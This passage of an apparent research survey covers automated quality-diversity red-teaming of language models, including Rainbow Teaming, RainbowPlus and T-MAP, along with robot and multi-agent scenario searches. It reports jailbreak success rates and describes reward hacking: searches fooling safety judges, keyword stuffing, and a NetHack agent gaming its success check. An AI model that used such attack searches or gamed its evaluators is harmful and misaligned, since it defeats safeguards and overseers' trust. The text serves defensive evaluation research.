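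The searches required a lot of compute. Each iteration took seven batches of model calls (two for the mutator, one for the target and four for the judge), or 14,000 batches per run. With 16 to 32 prompts in a batch, the search generated 320 to 640 offspring for every prompt in the final archive. A run typically took about two days on a cluster of A100 GPUs.

The method's success rate was much lower in a second experiment, which used JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 specific harmful behaviors. Samvelyan and colleagues generated ten prompts for each behavior and gave the target four chances to respond to each prompt. Llama Guard counted 66 successes among the 1,000 prompts, covering 41 behaviors, while the benchmark's own classifier counted only 8, covering 7. PAIR, a method in which an attacking model repeatedly revises a prompt for one given behavior, did worse. With the same mutator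 and 2,000 prompts, it had 14 successes by Llama Guard's count and 1 by the benchmark classifier's.

The drop from 92% to less than 7% probably occurs because a fixed behavior removes the choice that a broad category allows. In a cell labeled "fraud", the mutator can write about any kind of fraud, and the search keeps whichever request the target answers most readily. The high rates therefore mean that the search could find some failure in nearly every category, not that the target would comply with most harmful requests in each one.

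#### Transfer to other models

To see whether the prompts exploit only weaknesses specific to one target, the researchers ran them on other models. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of four responses, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model attacked during the search | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
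| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts kept half of their original success rate on a new model, but this varied widely with the model they were searched against. Prompts found against the two Llama models kept about 62% and 72%, while those found against Mistral kept only 23%. A search against a weak target can succeed with prompts that a better-trained model easily refuses. A tester who cannot make thousands of calls to the final target should therefore search against a robust substitute.

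The prompts also transferred to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, whose weights were not public. None of them came from a search against GPT-4o itself, so the 66% figure does not estimate what a direct search would have achieved.

### Training the target on its own failures

The adversarial prompts in an archive can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts. They used the prompts from 12 archives for training and held out the other 300. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs.

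After this training, the success rate of the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. The benefit extended to prompts from a different method, as PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench behaviors fell from 14% to zero. Scores on general tests barely changed; the score on grade-school mathematics, for example, went from 22.4% to 21.9%.

The researchers then ran a fresh search of 2,000 iterations against the retrained model. It reached a success rate of 39%.

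The two results differ so much because they measure different things. The held-out prompts came from the same method, grid and original model as the training prompts. The 0.3% rate shows that the model learned to refuse even unseen prompts of this kind. But these prompts were not adapted to the retrained model. The fresh search tried every new prompt on that model and built on whatever worked, so it could find weaknesses that the training had not fixed. It ended with working prompts for about 39 of the 100 cells.

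The success rate fell by a factor of about 300 on the held-out prompts but only 2.4 when the search was run again, so a developer who reported only the held-out result would greatly exaggerate the improvement. A longer search might have found even more prompts that worked. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would make the model more robust, but they tested only one round.

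It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a general tendency to refuse. Every training example paired an adversarial prompt with a refusal, which can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that look similar. The helpfulness score from a reward model fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513, but the results do not include a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its next generation of models, treats this rate as essential to measure alongside safety, because a model could be perfectly safe by refusing every request but would then be useless.

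### A memory of earlier prompts

Rainbow Teaming discards a cell's old prompt when a new one replaces it. Toh and colleagues give each cell a memory of its last three successful mutations, with a short comment from a critic model on how well each one worked. When the search next targets that cell, the mutator is given these prompts and comments before it rewrites the parent in the required attack style. This resembles language model crossover, except that the examples come from the target cell's history and include feedback.

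In their test on Llama 2-chat 7B, with 11 risk categories and ten attack styles, the success rate was 74% with the memory and 54% without. Two categories, privacy and specialized advice, account for about three-fifths of the gain, and five of the eleven did not change. In one of those five, the success rate was zero with both methods. Its ten cells would have kept a low fitness, and the sampling rule directs most of the search to low-fitness cells.

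Successes were also spread more evenly across the risk categories. Shannon's evenness index, which equals 1 when every category has the same number of successes, rose from 0.89 to 0.95. The index does not measure how similar the prompts within a category are.

Storing more prompts did not always raise the success rate, which after 1,000 iterations was 62% with two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. Long lists of similar examples may encourage the model to copy them, as they did with binary strings in language model crossover, but the pattern is irregular enough that it could also be due to chance.

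Toh and colleagues also used their archive to generate more prompts. GPT-4 wrote 271 variations on the 81 successful prompts, and 61% of the variations worked. A finished archive is therefore an easy starting point for a larger dataset, though the variations stay close to failures the search had already found.

### Several offspring at a time

Most mutations fail to improve on the current elite, so another way to speed up the search is to produce several and keep the best. *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2024) generates multiple mutations in each iteration and ranks them with a scoring function. If each mutation has a 10% chance of beating the elite, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one improvement to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This requires more work from the mutator, and the ranking has to be good enough to identify the best mutation.

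They tried three scorers: Llama Guard, a language model acting as judge, and a reward model trained to predict human preferences. With the reward model, the search reached a 95% success rate, which they describe as 46% higher than Rainbow Teaming's. It also cut the time to reach a 90% success rate by 15.2%.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) also changes the archive. The mutator writes up to 20 offspring per iteration, and a small safety classifier scores each response by the probability that it is unsafe. Every offspring whose response scores above 0.6 enters the cell without replacing any stored prompt. Scoring makes such large cells practical because comparing M offspring with m stored prompts in pairs would take M × m judgments, whereas scoring each offspring once takes M.

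This yielded about 10,400 prompts instead of 100 after 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, an open model from the French company Mistral. On prompts seeded from one public dataset, 87% of the full collection succeeded, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. A version that kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell reached 96%. The wording in that smaller version was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's, but the test did not measure variety across the full collection.

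The fixed threshold discards potential stepping stones. It rejects a new prompt with a score of 0.5 even if that prompt is the best found so far for its cell. Large cells therefore provide many parents where the target already fails, but only the seeds where it resists attack. This could matter most against robust targets.

Dang and colleagues also compared their method with nine others on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any prompt derived from it worked. Across 12 models, *RainbowPlus* had an average success rate of 81.1%, and the best competitor, AutoDAN-Turbo, had 77.2%. Almost all of this lead came from one old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, where the rates were 79.0% and 36.3%. Without it, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. *RainbowPlus* had a clearer advantage in speed, with an average runtime of 1.45 hours against AutoDAN-Turbo's 13.5.

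Both methods did much worse on the two commercial models in the comparison. *RainbowPlus* succeeded on 29% of requests to GPT-4o Mini and 6% of requests to GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 20.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues suggest that their method was held back by the lack of a warm-up phase to refine its prompts. The near-perfect success rates of 2024 were therefore partly due to the open models of that time.

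### How strong was the baseline?

Rainbow Teaming scored far lower in these later comparisons than in the original paper. Toh and colleagues measured 54% on Llama 2-chat 7B, the same target on which the original method had reached more than 90%. Dang and colleagues measured from about 3% to 64%, depending on the target and the seed prompts. Pala and colleagues' figure of "46% higher" implies a baseline of 49% if it means percentage points and 65% if it means a relative increase.

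Smaller mutators are a likely reason. The original search used a model with 70 billion parameters, while Toh and colleagues used one with 7 billion and *RainbowPlus* used one with 3 billion. Toh and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results and mainly blame their smaller mutator. Different classifiers and risk categories may also have contributed.

The variants may therefore be compensating for a weak mutator. A small model that often fails to follow its instructions benefits from seeing earlier successes, and producing 20 offspring gives it more chances to get one right. A stronger model may not need either. The comparisons support using these variants when computing power is limited, but they do not establish that any of them would beat the original search with its original mutator.

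The same number of iterations can also take different amounts of time. Against Gemma 2 9B, *RainbowPlus* ran for 8.4 hours on average and Rainbow Teaming for 1.2, but against Llama 3.1 8B, *RainbowPlus* took 10.8 hours and Rainbow Teaming 14.8. A fair test would give both methods the same number of model calls and the same mutator.

### Use by developers and later extensions

Meta has used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis partly based on work at the company. The statement, from the method's lead author, includes no figures for the method's contribution and does not identify which Llama 3 models benefited. The 2024 search against Llama 3-Instruct 8B still succeeded in about 92% of cells.

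Such a method would fit into Meta's general procedure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes recurring rounds of red teaming whose findings go into the safety benchmarks and the data for safety tuning. Human experts led this work, with some help from automated attacks similar to PAIR. Repeating the rounds makes sense because, in the fine-tuning experiment, a single round left many weaknesses for the next search to find.

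The same red team found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful outputs than single prompts. Rainbow Teaming and the three variants above search only for single prompts. *RedTWIZ* (2025) extends the approach of *Ferret* to conversations. Its archive is again a ten-by-ten grid, but each cell holds a sequence of user messages, and the fitness score applies to the conversation. It focuses on getting the target to write malicious code.

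*PersonaTeaming* (2025) changes the mutation step instead. The mutator writes as a persona, such as a security expert or an ordinary user, and the method can generate new personas during the search. The personas vary the prompts in ways that the grid of risks and styles does not control.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* applies MAP-Elites to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The archive sorts attacks by strategy and by how they encode the request, and the search found a different pattern of weaknesses in each model. A single success rate would have hidden these differences, which developers need to know to decide what to repair.

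## How the search decides that a failure is worse

The success rates of Rainbow Teaming and its variants are counts of verdicts by language models. The search uses similar verdicts to decide whether a new prompt takes over a cell. An error at that stage does more damage than an error in the final count, because the wrong prompt replaces a better one in the archive and may become a parent of later prompts.

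### Scores and pairwise comparisons

A search can rank two failures by scoring them separately or by comparing them directly. A scorer gives each response r a number s(r), and a new candidate replaces the cell's current elite if the score of its response, s(r′), is higher than the score of the elite's response. A pairwise judge reads both responses and picks the worse one. RainbowPlus uses scores, and Rainbow Teaming uses comparisons.

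Samvelyan and colleagues chose to compare responses with each other partly because a fixed scale has a maximum. Llama Guard's score is a probability, so once an elite's response scores 1, no later response can score higher, however harmful it is, and the cell stops improving. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, uses pairwise judging for the same reason.

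Samvelyan and colleagues also argue that a search will exploit a fixed scorer. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behavior that raises the proxy reward used by the optimizer while lowering the true reward the designer wants. In a failure search, the proxy is the judge's verdict and the true reward is the harm in the target's response. Samvelyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models agreed with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and they expect this difference to matter especially under optimization.

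### The test in Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2-chat 7B. One version of the search used the usual pairwise judge, while the other replaced an elite whenever Llama Guard gave the new response a higher probability of being unsafe than the elite's response. The researchers then used GPT-4 and Llama Guard to measure the success rates of both archives.

The score-based search had a higher success rate than the comparison-based search according to Llama Guard, but a lower one according to GPT-4, which neither search had used. The researchers conclude that the score-based search had overfitted to Llama Guard, and they also found its prompts worse when they read them. They plot the success rates without giving the final values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The plots also show that the score-based search soon reached the maximum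 score of 1.0 and rarely updated its archive afterward, while the comparison-based search kept replacing prompts even after it had filled its archive with successful ones.

The two versions also used different models, so this isn't a clean test of pairwise comparison against scoring. The pairwise judge was a large general model, which might have been harder to exploit than Llama Guard even if it had given scores. The continuing updates are also weak evidence of progress. The judge was instructed to name one response as more harmful, with no option of a tie, so the search could keep replacing elites with prompts whose responses were no more harmful.

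### The costs of comparison

Language models tend to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict flips, declaring a tie or asking a person. Rainbow Teaming judges each pair twice in each order and takes a majority vote, so a judge that always prefers the first response produces a two–two split. These four judgments make up more than half of the search's model calls.

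Swapping the order of two answers does not correct a model's preference for a certain style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) recorded which answer in a pair a model preferred, then rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when the model scored each answer separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the four models tested declared a tie in 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons but gave identical separate scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

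Both answers in that last test had followed every instruction, so it was correct to give them the same top score. The test therefore doesn't show that a scorer could rank two severe failures, which is where the ceiling is a problem. The flips are more worrying for a failure search, because a response with a confident tone could replace a more harmful one in its cell.

Pairwise preferences can also be inconsistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that language models' preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A cell could then keep changing prompts indefinitely, with each replacement appearing to be an improvement. A cell's recorded score, by contrast, can only rise. In the study's own test on paper reviews, comparison matched human judgments better than scoring did, but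 the advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the scores. The models had ranked the papers similarly under both methods, and only the placement of the scores on the scale was poor. An archive update needs only the ranking, so scores may work about as well as comparisons until they reach the ceiling.

### How an archive multiplies errors

Suppose the target never fails in a certain cell, and a scorer wrongly marks 5% of harmless responses as failures. The search tries 20 prompts in this cell. The chance that the scorer gets all of them right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

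1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The archive keeps the highest-scoring of the 20 prompts, so a single false alarm can leave the cell with a false elite, a prompt recorded as a success although the target did not fail. If the scorer correctly judges 95% of harmless responses, a search over 100 such cells would report about 64 kinds of failure in a target that has none.

The table shows how this chance depends on the error rate and the number of tries. The larger number of tries, 320, is the low end of what Rainbow Teaming generated per cell. In the last two columns, a prompt counts as a success only if a second, independent evaluation confirms the first.

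| False-positive rate | 20 tries | 320 tries | 20 tries, confirmed | 320 tries, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 1% | 18% | 96% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

Rainbow Teaming is more likely to choose low-fitness cells as destinations, so a cell in which the target never fails receives more tries than most, and each try is another chance of a false alarm. If the same scorer supplies the fitness, a false alarm also makes the cell look solved, so the search shifts its tries to other cells.

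The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the 20 prompts were near-copies of each other and the scorer treated them all alike, the chance would be close to 5%. But when a phrase causes a scoring error in one cell, offspring can inherit the phrase and carry the error into other cells, so false elites may come in groups.

Pairwise judges can also let a harmless candidate take a cell. If a cell holds a real failure and the judge wrongly prefers a harmless challenger 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 harmless challengers will displace it. The next real failure will probably beat the harmless elite, whereas in a score-based archive, a harmless elite with a score of 0.99 keeps out a real failure that scores 0.9.

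*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found an effect of repeated attempts when it compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its characters. Standard practice counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful.

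### Testing elites again

The table suggests that a few extra evaluations can guard against random errors. Confirming every apparent success once cuts the chance of a false elite from 64% to about 5%. In the cell where the target never fails, this adds an average of only one evaluation to the 20, because the scorer gives one false positive on average.

Requiring a failure to repeat means the search will miss some real failures. A prompt that makes the target fail in half of its runs has a 50% chance of causing a failure in one run but only a 25% chance of causing two in a row. Recording the share of runs that fail would avoid a strict pass-or-fail decision and show the tester how reproducible the failure is.

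Roboticists have studied this problem because a simulated robot may walk well once by luck. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, call the archive that a noisy search returns an illusory archive. To correct it, they estimate each elite's true fitness and descriptor, if necessary from the median of 512 repeated evaluations, and sort the elites into an empty grid. Some elites lose fitness, and others move to a different cell. Lucky elites inflate the QD-score, so it means little before this correction.

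Evaluating every new solution many times is safe but slow. With a budget of 1,024 evaluations per round, a method that tests each solution 32 times can try only 32 new ones. It also tends to reject fragile solutions that might have led to better ones. Flageat and colleagues instead spend a quarter of each round's evaluations on solutions already in the archive, mostly those ranked highest in their cells. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so if the top one scores worse when retested, another can replace it.

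On a set of simulated robot tasks, this method did at least as well as the best existing method on every task, and it beat all existing methods on the task that was hardest to explore. Standard MAP-Elites, which tests each solution once, was among the worst on every task. In a second experiment, the researchers added re-evaluation to an existing algorithm without raising its budget of 128 evaluations per round. This reduced the number of new solutions per round from 128 to 96, but the algorithm's corrected QD-score was higher on all three tasks.

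The robots' luck came from random variation, such as their starting positions, which averages out over many runs. Much of a language model's error remains after averaging. If a particular wording makes a judge mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, repeated runs will probably produce the same mistake.

### Prompts that fool the judge

The first version of Rainbow Teaming ran into this kind of error, according to its lead author, Mikayel Samvelyan. He is quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior. That version used a classifier's probability that a response was unsafe as the fitness. The search found prompts that broke the target's safeguards, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work.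 The team switched to a pairwise judge, which Samvelyan describes as more resistant to this exploitation.

The account gives no figures, but it agrees with the published test, in which the score-based search did better only according to the model it had optimized against. It also explains why a benchmark of ordinary responses can overstate a judge's reliability during a search. The search moves toward unusual texts and, among those, favors the ones that the judge scores too high.

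Ordinary text can be enough to exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the instructions of an AI agent whose explanations a judge was grading. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Scores rose although the explanations had not improved. The judge had seemed well calibrated because it agreed with 80% of human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but it agreed with only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

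*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as several attacks progressed. One of these attacks used a judge's verdicts to guide its search. When a different safety judge scored the responses this attack elicited from Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a harmful response above a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### Automatic and human verdicts on cyberattack prompts

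In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that lead models to help with cyberattacks. The archive combined ten attack tactics cataloged by MITRE with ten ranges of prompt length. One language model analyzed each response and another decided whether it was malicious, following the method of CyberSecEval, a Meta benchmark. The researchers also used CyberSecEval for the final automatic verdicts, and human experts then judged the results.

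| Target | Automatic judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The experts judged that the search had found malicious responses for most cells. But a perfect automatic score was almost guaranteed, because the search had used the same kind of verdict to choose its prompts. The automatic score also did not show a possible difference between small and large targets. That difference is uncertain because the experts checked only one run per target, while the automatic figures come from three.

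The same researchers had earlier found that automatic judges were a good substitute for people in judging general safety. Across 100 pairs of prompts and responses, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time. The overall success rate was 66% according to GPT-4 and 70% according to the annotators. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these overall rates, but an archive tends to keep prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successful. Good agreement on a fixed sample is therefore not enough to show that a judge can safely guide a search.

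### Checks outside the search

People can judge the 100 elites at the end of a full search, but not the tens of thousands of prompts it generates. If there are too many elites to read, they can check a random sample of the apparent successes and multiply the reported success rate by the share they confirm. This corrects the rate but does not recover real failures that false ones replaced in the archive. Checking some elites during the search, before they have many offspring, would limit that loss.

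A second judge that the search never uses can check far more prompts. The comparison with GPT-4 exposed the overfitting to Llama Guard this way, and *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* similarly uses GPT-5-mini to guide the optimization and GPT-5 for most of the measurements. But judges share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, and averaging their scores did not help much. On responses that all the other judges had misclassified, a judge's accuracy typically fell from a little over half to less than a third.

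Those figures would be too pessimistic for ordinary responses, because the audit included only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged, which left out obvious refusals that any judge can recognize. But the apparent successes in an archive were selected in a similar way, so a second judge would face similarly hard cases.

A narrower question can make a judge much more reliable. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests whether coding agents cheat on programming problems. With GPT-5 as the judge, it found one false accusation on the unambiguous problems and no missed cases of known cheating. The researchers expect larger programs with more complex goals to be harder to judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and it replaces the single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks. This method misses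 some successes in order to avoid false ones, which suits an archive. But the researchers warn that attacks optimized against it could exploit it, so it is safer as a final check than as the fitness score.

When a failure changes something outside the text, the search may not need a judge to score it. In the flour market, a program can count the unfilled orders, and the scenario's wording cannot bias the count. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends deterministic checks of this kind. They are harder to apply when the harm lies in what a response says.

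A score based on a measured effect can still reward the wrong behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon of the game *NetHack*. The program recorded a success when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random until one looks like the Oracle. It achieved a 40% success rate, and the researchers discovered the trick only when they examined its runs. A market search could similarly reward a scenario that made the simulator lose track of orders the agents had filled.

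## Searching over scenarios for agents, robots and multi-agent systems

Testing a market, a robot arm, a football team or an agent that sends email requires running it, because the failure happens over time. For example, a program can count a market's unfilled orders only after the market has run for a day. Each step the target takes may look harmless on its own, and the harm may come only from the sequence.

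Running a scenario x produces a record h(x) of everything that happened, and the search can compute the fitness f(h(x)) and the descriptor d(h(x)) from this record. The descriptor can therefore describe events, such as how close two objects came, as well as the text that set them up. But a run requires far more resources than one chat response. Chance may also affect it, so two runs of the same scenario can have different fitness values or even belong in different cells.

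### A robot arm and two bottles

Researchers in robotics used MAP-Elites in this way before anyone used language models as mutators. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a shared-autonomy system, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps the arm get there. A scenario consists of the positions of two or three bottles on a table and five sideways errors in a simulated user's path to one of them. Mutation adds a little random noise to these numbers. Fitness is the time the arm needs to reach the right bottle, capped at ten seconds.

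Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how much steering error the system tolerates and how far apart the bottles must be, so they made these two quantities the descriptor, with 100 intervals for the error and 25 for the distance. Finding the worst possible scenario would have been of little use, because a user who always steers the wrong way is easy to guess and unlikely to occur.

After 10,000 scenarios with two bottles, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the grid. Random sampling had filled 48%, and CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that looks for a single best solution, had filled 39%. The gap was larger on a second grid, which replaced the steering error with an estimate of how rational the user appeared. MAP-Elites again filled 63%, compared with 22% for random sampling and 25% for CMA-ES.

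Random sampling did poorly because evenly spread scenarios do not give evenly spread descriptors. For example, each steering error lies between −5 and 5 centimeters, so the chance that all five are within 1 centimeter of zero is (1/5)⁵, or about three in 10,000 attempts. MAP-Elites can reach the same region in small steps by changing a scenario that is already close to it.

The most surprising failure appeared in the cells where the user steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood directly behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the arm got stuck at the near one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the system's cost function, which gives an object a lower cost once the arm is close to it. As the arm passed the near bottle, the system assigned a high probability to it being the user's goal, and the system's own command canceled the user's weak input. Removing the lower cost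 solved the problem. A real user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have to work against the robot's own command.

The descriptor did not include whether the bottles stood in a line. The search could still find this failure because the grid had cells for accurate steering, where scenarios did not have to compete with those of very clumsy users. The researchers also reproduced failures from the simulation on a real arm and joystick, so these failures are unlikely to be only artifacts of the simulator.

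These scenarios were deterministic, so one run of each was enough. For systems with randomness, Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe several remedies from earlier work. The simplest is to run each scenario several times and average its fitness and descriptor. A search can also use the results of similar scenarios to improve an estimate, or increase the number of repeats as the archive improves.

### Football positions that expose a trained team

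*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a team of agents. Its method, MADRID, searches for tactical errors by TiZero, a system trained for 45 days on many machines to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Ten learned agents control the outfield players on each side. A scenario is defined by the starting coordinates of these 20 players and the ball, and play lasts 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Mutation again adds random noise to the coordinates, and the method uses no language model.

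A position from which TiZero concedes a goal does not necessarily reveal an error. If the opponent has the ball in front of an empty goal, any team would concede. MADRID therefore uses regret as its fitness, which measures how much better another team would have done in TiZero's place. The best possible team is unknown, so the search uses weaker reference teams and calculates

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

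V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from the given position. Play stops at the first goal. A goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1, and no goal as 0. Suppose the reference team scores against TiZero in three of four runs and nobody scores in the fourth, so the first term is 0.75. TiZero then takes over the reference team's position and concedes in one of four runs, and nobody scores in the other three, so the second term is −0.25. The regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

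The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. A further dimension holds 51 reference teams, made up of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programmed teams, which brings the grid to 8,160 cells. Each elite comes with a demonstration of better play from the same position.

In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference team outperformed TiZero. Across all reference teams, the reference team scored in about 70% of cases. On random positions without a search, average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was the stronger team. A variant of MADRID kept the archive but filled it with fresh random positions instead of mutating old ones. It nearly matched MADRID at first and then fell behind, which is good evidence that the stored positions served as stepping stones.

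Videos of the highest-regret positions showed several recognizable errors. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes shot into its own goal. It failed to pass to teammates in better positions, although even the simple programmed teams made those passes. Its players also sprinted constantly and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walked slowly with the ball could get past three defenders and score.

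The regret values are probably too high, because each is an average of only four runs, and an archive that keeps the highest scores tends to keep lucky ones. For example, if the reference team and TiZero would each score half the time from some position and never concede, the true regret is zero, but the measured regret would be at least 0.5 about 14% of the time. The errors seen in the videos are therefore stronger evidence than the exact regret values.

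Samvelyan's doctoral thesis ends its account of MADRID with the question of whether a similar approach could test systems that affect billions of people. Rainbow Teaming applied the archive to language models, but it searched for single prompts instead of MADRID's unfolding situations.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for wordings of a task that make such a robot fail. A robot may succeed at "push coke can" but miss the can when the same request is worded more formally.

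The Q-DIG method uses GPT-4o to mutate instructions for a robot. The model receives an image of the scene, an earlier instruction and one of eight styles, such as slang, rare vocabulary or unnecessary adverbs, and rewrites the instruction in that style. It produces five sets of ten candidates, and the search keeps the set whose members differ most in meaning. After the robot has tried each instruction several times in simulation, a language model classifies the style the instruction actually has, and this label determines its cell.

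The researchers did not want instructions that are simply impossible to understand. They therefore defined fitness as

J = p(1 − p),

where p is the share of runs that fail. J is highest when the robot fails half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Q-DIG's search ran for only 3 to 12 iterations because the robot simulations were computationally demanding, but it filled 97% of the style categories on one set of tasks and 91% on another. Embodied Red Teaming, an earlier method that asks a model for varied instructions and shows it previous failures, filled about 33% on both. This comparison favors Q-DIG because only Q-DIG used the eight styles as targets. The methods' instructions were about equally varied on a measure of word overlap. Participants in a 40-person study ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most natural.

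*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the instruction unchanged and varies the scene through 25 numbers that set object positions, camera, lighting and colors. CMA-ES proposes these numbers, so no language model is involved. If a change would alter the task, for example by moving a bowl far from the plate it should be next to, a repair program makes the smallest correction that restores the required arrangement.

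This method, Q-DEG, uses the target robot model's internal activations as its descriptor. It records them at the start of each run and reduces them to two numbers, which place the scene on a 100 by 100 grid. Two scenes thus count as different if the robot model processes them differently. Fitness is the share of four runs that fail, but a scene in which all four fail gets a fitness of zero. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes where the robot sometimes succeeds because they planned to train it on its own successful runs.

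Both rules leave out some serious failures. The table compares them on scenarios with different true failure rates. J is multiplied by four so that its maximum is 1.

| True failure rate | Q-DIG fitness | Chance that all four Q-DEG runs fail, giving a fitness of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 6% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 66% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

An ordinary instruction that always makes the robot fail would therefore get the lowest fitness, although a tester would want to know about it. Given one of Q-DIG's instructions, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts in simulation but failed all 10 in the real world, so a search on the real robot would have given that instruction a fitness of zero. Regret avoids this problem as long as some reference system can do the task. Without a reference system, a tester could ask people to confirm that the instruction is clear and the task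 possible, and then use the failure rate as the fitness.

The rules make more sense when the aim is to produce training data. Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which the robot failed sometimes but not always, using a budget of 3,200 runs for each robot model. CMA-ES without an archive found about as many against two of the three models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found more than CMA-ES against the most robust model, π0.5. After training on its own successes in these scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 82% of runs on new Q-DEG scenes, up from 38%. Its success rate on the original tasks fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

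Training on Q-DIG's instructions gave more mixed results. The robot model OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on new Q-DIG instructions rose from 64% to 89%. In a second simulator, its success rate on new instructions rose from 37% to 52%, but training on simple rephrasings raised it to 61%. A real robot arm failed all ten attempts at one instruction before training and succeeded in seven afterward. These results support training on varied failures, but they do not show that an archive is always the best source of them.

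### Agents that use tools

A language model with tools can cause harm through a series of actions, such as reading a file and then sending its contents to someone. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for prompts that lead such agents to complete harmful tasks. As in Rainbow Teaming, a language model mutates the prompts and the archive is a grid, here with eight risk categories and eight attack styles. The method differs in using the execution trace, which records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

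Each iteration selects a parent from the cells with the most successful prompts and picks a destination uniformly at random from all 64 cells. One language model reads the parent's trace to identify what worked and the trace of the destination's current elite to identify what went wrong. The mutator uses both analyses to write a new prompt for the destination.

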